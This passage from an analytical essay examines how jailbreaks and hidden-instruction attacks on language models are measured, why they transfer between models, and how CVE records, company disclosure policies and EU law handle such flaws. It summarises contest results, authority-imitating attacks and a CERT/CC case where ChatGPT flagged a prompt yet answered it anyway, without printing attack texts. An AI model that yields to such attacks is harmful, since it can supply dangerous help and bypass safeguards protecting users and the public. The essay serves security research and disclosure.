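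With this many attempts, every model was likely to fail at least once. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. How the failures were spread across scenarios is more informative. Participants attacked Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000 times, an average of 324 attempts for each of the 37 scenarios in the main contest. At a uniform success rate of 0.5%, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack, but 24 had none. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. Even allowing for uneven effort, Claude's remaining weaknesses seem to be concentrated in certain situations, which might make them easier to fix.

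Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Transfer was much stronger in one direction:

| Origin of the attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 | Not a test of transfer | 44% to 81% |
| Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

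They suggest that an attack that can overcome strong safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. A simpler possible explanation is that attacks differ in strength and models differ in resistance. An attack strong enough for the most resistant model would then usually work on the others, while few of the attacks that work on the least resistant model would work on the most resistant. This asymmetry would appear even if the models were weak for different reasons, provided that strong attacks combined several techniques.

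The contest may also have exaggerated how often attacks transfer, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for the next, so the attacks were not independent. On the other hand, attacks did not always work again on the model they came from, so even two identical models would not have had a transfer rate of 100%.

One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as evidence of a weakness in something the models share, such as training to follow instructions. This is reasonable because the attacks imitated authority, which works only on a system that has learned to obey it. All nine models were also trained by gradient descent, so the contest does not rule that out as the cause, but a weakness in how models rank instructions fits this attack better. The ring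 attack on Go programs also worked on several systems.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results from a more recent contest, held in November 2026. Across 24 models, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so large differences between models remain. These rates do not show whether models in general have become safer, because the tasks and participants differed from those in earlier contests.

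### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how much work a jailbreak takes. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which get past a system's safeguards across a range of harmful subjects. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says they found one in every system they tested, though the expert time needed had increased for some models and subjects.

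Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. The time also varied by subject. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

These times measure how much effort an attack takes a skilled team, which helps a company judge how much protection it has, but they do not measure how many weaknesses remain. Once an expert has found a universal jailbreak, someone else may be able to copy it in seconds, unless the company notices and blocks it.

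In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much it cost to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. This is consistent with the institute's finding, because a system can resist everything one team tries within its budget and still have a weakness that another team would find.

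Companies' own figures depend just as much on the choice of attack. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against instructions injected directly and 97.13% robust against those hidden in outside material (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). By those figures, direct attacks succeeded about once in 10,000 attempts and hidden ones about once in 35. An agent that reads many web pages a day is exposed mainly to hidden attacks.

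Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse include newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates are low, but an attacker can usually try more than once. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give about a 51% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards at least once, and a 95% chance for Gemini 4 Neon's.

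### Why success rates differ

In the contest on hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the least vulnerable. Every model was trained with gradient descent, so the difference must have come from something else, such as the training data, the safety training or the protections around the model.

Public results rarely separate these causes. Fredrikson told Kahn that the models in Gray Swan's public contests all have guardrails, while some of its private contests use models without them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of attacks succeed against one model and its filter blocks nine-tenths of those, while 2% succeed against another and its filter blocks half. With the filters in place, 1% of attacks would succeed against either system. If an attacker found a way around the filters, attacks would succeed five times as often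 against the first model as against the second.

Permissions complicate comparisons of agents in the same way. An agent that must ask its user before sending money may fall for a hidden instruction without causing any loss. Dziemian and colleagues largely controlled for this by giving every model the same tasks and tools, although models that could not process images skipped the tasks that required this ability. They concluded that a model's family and training recipe mattered more than its general ability. But models from one company may also run behind the same filters, so a difference between families may not come from training.

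General ability explains little of the variation in attack success rates. In their data, the correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, so ability accounted for about 10% of the variation. With only 13 models, this correlation could easily have been chance. Davies gives almost the same share for resistance to jailbreaks and attributes the safety gains to engineering investment.

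Two of the institute's comparisons suggest that protections outside the model matter a lot. According to Davies, models whose parameters anyone can download were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A company that runs its own model can add filters and block users who keep attacking it, but someone who downloads a model can leave them out. The gap between biological misuse and other subjects is also hard to attribute to the learning algorithm, because developers have a strong reason to guard against biological misuse first, through extra training, special filters or both.

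Rerunning old attacks on a newer model can overstate its improvement. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on 16%. The collection included attacks chosen because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro, so the test favoured the newer model. Some of the improvement may be real, but measuring it would require people to develop new attacks against both models.

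A fairer test of training would use the same attackers, tasks and permissions for each model, and run every model with and without its filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index for current models, partly does this by separating the model's refusals from those of the API, the service through which customers use the model. A refusal by the API shows that the company's system stopped the request, but not what the model would have done.

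## Vulnerability records, company policies and the law

Anyone who publishes a vulnerability record has to name an affected product and find someone to notify, often before anyone knows what caused the flaw. Companies decide which flaws they will accept reports about, and lawmakers decide which flaws a developer is legally responsible for. Their decisions show who they expect to act, but are much weaker evidence of where a flaw comes from.

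### One chatbot or many services

In 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published two notes on jailbreaks, less than three months apart, and placed the flaws at different levels. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), released on 30 January, attributes a jailbreak to ChatGPT-4o alone. CERT/CC staff reproduced it several times in a row. Each time, ChatGPT removed the prompt with a statement that it broke the usage policies, but answered it anyway. Part of the system had detected the attack, so the failure lay partly in the software around the model. CERT/CC reported that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, but did not describe the change.

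The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* on 25 April 2025. One jailbreak worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other worked on seven of them. Almost the same wording worked on every affected service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems".

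DeepSeek disagreed, calling the problem a traditional jailbreak "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its protection. An architectural flaw should persist when a developer changes only the training data, but neither DeepSeek nor CERT/CC reported testing this. The other six companies in the note's vendor list (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X) gave no statement.

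The note is also inconsistent. According to its solutions section, various vendors had made statements and altered their services, but the vendor list contains only DeepSeek's reply. The list marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by one of the jailbreaks, while the description includes it among the affected services. Anyone counting affected products from such records would get different totals from different parts of the same page.

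The same researcher reported the ChatGPT-4o jailbreak and one of the two jailbreaks in the April note. The January note includes no tests on other chatbots, so it doesn't show that the flaw was limited to ChatGPT-4o. The April note shows that a weakness affects services from more than one company, but those services have too much in common to tell from the note what causes it.

### Records that concern a trained model

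A few CVE identifiers concern a model itself. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, covers Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter. The filter put its scores in email headers. An attacker who collected enough scores could train a copy of its model, study the copy and write malicious emails that would score well.

This attack combines two weaknesses, because the headers exposed the scores and an attacker who understood the model could fool it. If Proofpoint hid the scores, the model would be harder to copy but would still make the same mistakes. The identifier covers both weaknesses, so readers can't tell from it whether the fault was in the model or in the product around it.

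The Face ID record is clearer about the remedy. According to *CVE-2019-8760* (2019), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a three-dimensional model built to look like a phone's owner might unlock the phone. The flaw has a severity score of 6.8 out of 10, and Apple addressed it with improved machine learning models in iOS 13. A user can therefore tell from the version number whether a phone has the fix, which is the main purpose of a CVE record.

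The Proofpoint record lists its flaw as an "incorrect comparison", and the Face ID record lists its flaw as an authentication issue. Both categories apply to software in general. A researcher who searched for records under CWE-1039, the entry on adversarial inputs, would find neither.

Records of prompt injection can name an application instead of a model. One record from February 2025, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, concerns GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private discussion. The record's weakness type, CWE-1427, attributes the fault to the way a product builds its prompts. But CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, which describes this weakness type, explains that the language model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious. Naming GitLab was useful to its customers because GitLab could release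 a new version of its product, but it does not show that the weakness began in that product.

### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

In NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, the chip maker argues that a trained model should almost never receive a CVE identifier. It proposes two test questions:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
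- Is the flaw unique to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no. Any model can give wrong answers to adversarial inputs or reveal something about its training data if attackers have unrestricted access to it. NVIDIA regards these as properties of machine learning systems "as a class", so an identifier for one model would only record a property that all models share. It blames the application that gives attackers this access, just as programmers blame a website, not its database, when the website passes a visitor's text to the database unchecked.

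NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately backdoored by poisoning the training data. The altered parameters are in a particular file, which users can identify and replace. Even in this case, NVIDIA often prefers other safeguards, such as checking where the data and model came from.

Spring and colleagues started from nearly the same facts as NVIDIA and also worried about hundreds of nearly identical records. But they concluded that gradient descent qualified for one identifier, while NVIDIA concludes that there should be none. Both advise developers to put protections around the model.

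The answer to NVIDIA's question about the intended function depends on what "function" means. A classifier that mistakes an altered stop sign for another sign has calculated correctly, and NVIDIA counts this as normal behaviour. On that reading, almost no wrong answer could be a flaw in the model. But MD5 also computes exactly what its designers specified, and it has a CVE identifier because it no longer does what people relied on it to do. The CVE Program still uses MD5's record as an example of an algorithm made insecure by advances in computing.

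NVIDIA also describes the CVE system more narrowly than the CVE Program does. NVIDIA limits vulnerabilities to violations of confidentiality, integrity or availability, whereas the program's definition also covers conditions that allow violations of a security policy. NVIDIA says CVE identifiers exist to track fixable weaknesses, but the program's rules recommend assigning them whether or not a fix is available.

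David C objects to the comparison with databases because a language model, unlike a database, does not keep commands separate from data. The application's developer can limit the resulting damage but cannot make the model keep the two separate.

NVIDIA's question about usefulness is stronger. A security team would learn nothing new from thousands of records if every model failed in the same way and had the same remedy. But models do not all fail equally, as the contest on hidden instructions showed, and users could install a repair for the Face ID flaw. An identifier works for a flaw that a new version fixes, as with Face ID, while a test score is better for a weakness that every model has to some degree.

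In 2022, people from both sides of this disagreement took part in a workshop on AI vulnerabilities. Jonathan Spring, then at CERT/CC's parent institute, and Daniel Rohrer of NVIDIA helped write the resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn et al., 2023). According to the report, AI vulnerabilities generally come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. If so, a record that names only an algorithm or only an application leaves out part of the cause. Musser, Lohn and colleagues also warned that a repair may require expensive retraining or be impossible, so companies may keep systems with known vulnerabilities in service.

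### How many identifiers a shared flaw gets

The CVE Program has no special rule for a flaw that comes from a training method. Its general rules, in the version that took effect on 25 August 2026, refer to products and code rather than parameters, so the right-hand column below is an extrapolation of how an organisation might apply them to trained models.

| Situation | Identifiers under the CVE rules | Possible case in machine learning |
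|---|---|---|
| Several products share the vulnerable code | One | Products that contain the same downloaded model |
| Several products have the flaw but do not share the code | Normally one each | Models that different companies trained independently |
| Nobody can use a shared specification securely | One | Gradient descent, as Spring and colleagues saw it |
| It is uncertain whether a secure way exists | Normally one for each known vulnerable implementation | Gradient descent, if the lack of a secure method is only a lack of knowledge |
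| An attacker gets past a detector that is bound to be imperfect | Normally none | Many attacks on a chatbot's filters |
| Someone has modified a product to make it malicious | The organisation may assign one | A backdoored model |

In their 2020 argument, Spring and colleagues could not rule out a secure way to use gradient descent. Under the current rule on uncertainty, that doubt favours separate identifiers for the affected products, which would create the large number of records that they and NVIDIA both wanted to avoid.

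The CVE Program's exception for imperfect detectors has changed since 2024. Under the earlier wording, getting past a detector could count as a vulnerability if, for example, the product explicitly claimed to detect a pattern and failed. Under the current wording, it can count if the technique is "fundamentally ineffective", among other cases, so the outcome depends more on how well the technique works than on what the company promised. A single attack that gets past a filter would probably not qualify, but a filter that every adaptive attacker defeats might. The rules do not settle whether a model's trained refusals count as a detector.

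Shared flaws in ordinary software have also been catalogued inconsistently. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* compares two flaws in HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic. Rapid Reset received a single identifier for the protocol, while CONTINUATION Flood received separate identifiers for dozens of affected products and none for the protocol. Neither flaw affected every use of the protocol, and no single fix removed either. The number of identifiers is therefore a poor guide to how general a flaw's cause is.

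The people who maintain the system have struggled to fit AI into it. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported that a survey of its AI working group had produced "surprisingly mixed results" about which cases deserved an identifier. By October, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group had drafted a playbook that covered prompt injection and flaws in loading model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. That is close to NVIDIA's view, but it does not justify excluding models altogether, because it describes only most cases.

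The companion list of weakness types, maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE, has a related difficulty. In April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses that are Specific to AI/ML Technology* acknowledged that it was "still difficult to distinguish common AI/ML related attacks from the underlying weaknesses". The four entries in this category cover the handling of adversarial inputs, the checking of a model's output, the building of prompts, and unsafe settings for running a model, and none of them names a training method.

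This follows because MITRE defines a weakness by the insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour came from the design, code, configuration or data. "Prompt injection" describes what an attacker does. A more precise description of the weakness an attacker could exploit is that the model does not reliably use the labels that mark where text came from. Even this description does not specify whether the training data, the error measure or the architecture caused the weakness.

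### What companies agree to hear about

OpenAI can assign CVE identifiers to flaws in its own products. Its policy dated 20 November (OpenAI, 2025) limits them to technical security flaws, which excludes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), jailbreaks and other ways around its content rules. OpenAI asks people to report those through separate channels. It also generally doesn't assign identifiers to flaws on its own servers, as opposed to those in software it distributes.

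That last exclusion has a practical reason, which is that customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs a model on its servers. But outsiders then have no public identifier for tracking the flaw from one version to the next. Because ChatGPT runs on those servers, the policy excludes a jailbreak like the one CERT/CC described in January 2025 on two grounds.

OpenAI's decision need not be final. Under the CVE rules, if an organisation announces in advance that it will not assign identifiers for certain publicly disclosed flaws, a higher body in the program must decide whether those flaws are vulnerabilities. The ban on deciding a case by its technology alone also covers cloud products. Flaws in hosted services can have CVE records, and the 2024 rules included a tag for them.

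Many companies draw similar lines. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 companies that build AI products handle reports from outsiders. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often the policies that mentioned a type of flaw accepted or excluded it:

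| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, so four acceptances out of five are weak evidence about the industry. Still, companies treated adversarial examples and jailbreaks very differently, though both are inputs that make a model respond wrongly. A clear technical boundary between flaws in models and flaws in products cannot explain the difference. It fits better with a concern about consequences, since companies most reliably accepted reports about threats to data and to their own models.

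The companies' explanations support this reading. Eight said that a type of report showed too little impact on security, and seven said that the behaviour was expected of a model. Five said that such failures were hard to reproduce, and two said that they could not patch them. Google said it rejected jailbreak reports because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely.

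A user who jailbreaks a chatbot may not harm any other customer, but could use the answer to harm someone outside the conversation. Whether a jailbreak counts as a security flaw therefore depends on whose interests the policy protects. Flaws that nobody can patch are still flaws, and they may be the kind most likely to come from something general, such as the training method. Policies that exclude them therefore remove some of the evidence about their cause.

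### What counts of records can show

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. One agent proposed a category for each record and another criticised the choice.

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain, such as software libraries | 1.05% | 1,340 |
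| Flaws that involve attacks specific to AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

About two-thirds of the AI-related records thus concerned conventional flaws. MITRE likewise observes that many supposed AI vulnerabilities in public reports are common software weaknesses in products that happen to use AI. Knowing this helps a company decide where to spend its security budget, because repairing a library does not require new research on training.

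The smaller figure is less certain, because even a rare sorting mistake matters when a category is this small. If the agents wrongly put 0.2% of the 126,000 unrelated records (an invented error rate) into the category of attacks specific to AI, that would be about 250 records, more than a third of the category. An attack such as prompt injection may also appear under the name of an application, so the category isn't a count of flawed models.

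Developers discuss far more security problems in AI projects than the CVE list contains. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) found 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share models and code. Fewer than 0.1% of them, or at most about 310, had a CVE identifier. Several discussions may concern the same flaw, and some may concern no real flaw, so not every discussion without an identifier represents a missing CVE record.

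The AI Vulnerability Database, a register made for AI, has not filled the gap. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), its public part held 40 vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and ten reports of concrete incidents, the latest from 2025. With so few entries, a change in number from one year to the next could reflect how much time its volunteers had.

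None of these collections can show whether gradient descent causes the vulnerabilities, because nearly all the AI products in them were trained with it. To compare one kind of product with another, a researcher would need to know how many of each exist and how hard people have tried to attack them. A popular chatbot attracts more testers than an obscure one, and a company that accepts jailbreak reports will seem to have more jailbreaks than one that refuses them.

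Records can be better evidence about repairs. If a company fixed one model and published what it changed, the record could show that the flaw was removable without changing the training method. A useful record would include the base model, the version, the stage of training that changed, and the success rates of both the original attack and new attacks of the same kind, before and after the fix. The Face ID record comes close but lacks these details.

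### Telling every affected developer

CERT/CC's April note shows how awkward it is to report a flaw shared by many companies' products. CERT/CC notified five of the seven listed vendors on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and then published one note for all of them. A researcher without such help would have to find each company's reporting channel and meet its definition of a vulnerability. More than a third of the companies Piao and colleagues surveyed had no such channel.

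In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, broad disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal threats, and a centre that passes each report to everyone the flaw may affect. The centre would matter most for attacks that transfer between models, because it could report a jailbreak to every developer whose model might be vulnerable, including companies that had built products on someone else's base model.

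Such a system would also produce better evidence than separate reports. If every developer ran the same attack a fixed number of times and disclosed the result, the record would show which models the attack failed to transfer to as well as those it worked on. Repeated trials matter because a language model's output is often partly random. An attack that works in 3 of 20 attempts is real, but a company that tried it once would probably see nothing wrong.

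The main drawback of sharing an attack more widely is that more people could leak it before a defense exists. This risk is greater for flaws that developers cannot repair quickly. Secrecy about an ordinary software flaw can end when a fixed version is available, but a weakness common to all models may have no such endpoint.

### Whether a common weakness counts against one product

The European Union's AI Act makes providers responsible for addressing weaknesses in their systems, whatever the cause. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article covers several of the attacks that NVIDIA attributes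 to machine learning in general.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

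The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. A chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers may fall outside the Act, which covers remote services mainly when a product needs them to work.

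Neither law makes an exception for a weakness that every competing product shares. A bank's supplier could not defend a vulnerable cheque reader just by pointing out that gradient descent produces vulnerable models. But the AI Act requires only an appropriate level of protection, so a single adversarial example would not by itself prove a breach. The supplier would have to show that its measures, such as having a person check large cheques, suited the risk.

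The Cyber Resilience Act is harder to apply. From December 2027, manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act ties this requirement to an assessment of the product's risks, so it probably depends on how the product is used. The bank's cheque reader would then need strong protection, while the student's copy of the same model would need hardly any. A literal reading is less plausible and could rule out almost every image classifier, since researchers know how to fool them. No court has ruled on the question because the requirement has not yet taken effect.

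American law was less specific when Musser and colleagues wrote their report. They recommended that US agencies responsible for cybersecurity explain how attacks on AI fit into their existing rules, and saw no need to amend the laws against hacking.

The Cyber Resilience Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. A company that builds a product on another developer's model could report a backdoor to that developer. If the company traced a weakness to gradient descent, it would have nobody to report it to, because nobody makes or maintains gradient descent, but it would still be responsible for its own product.
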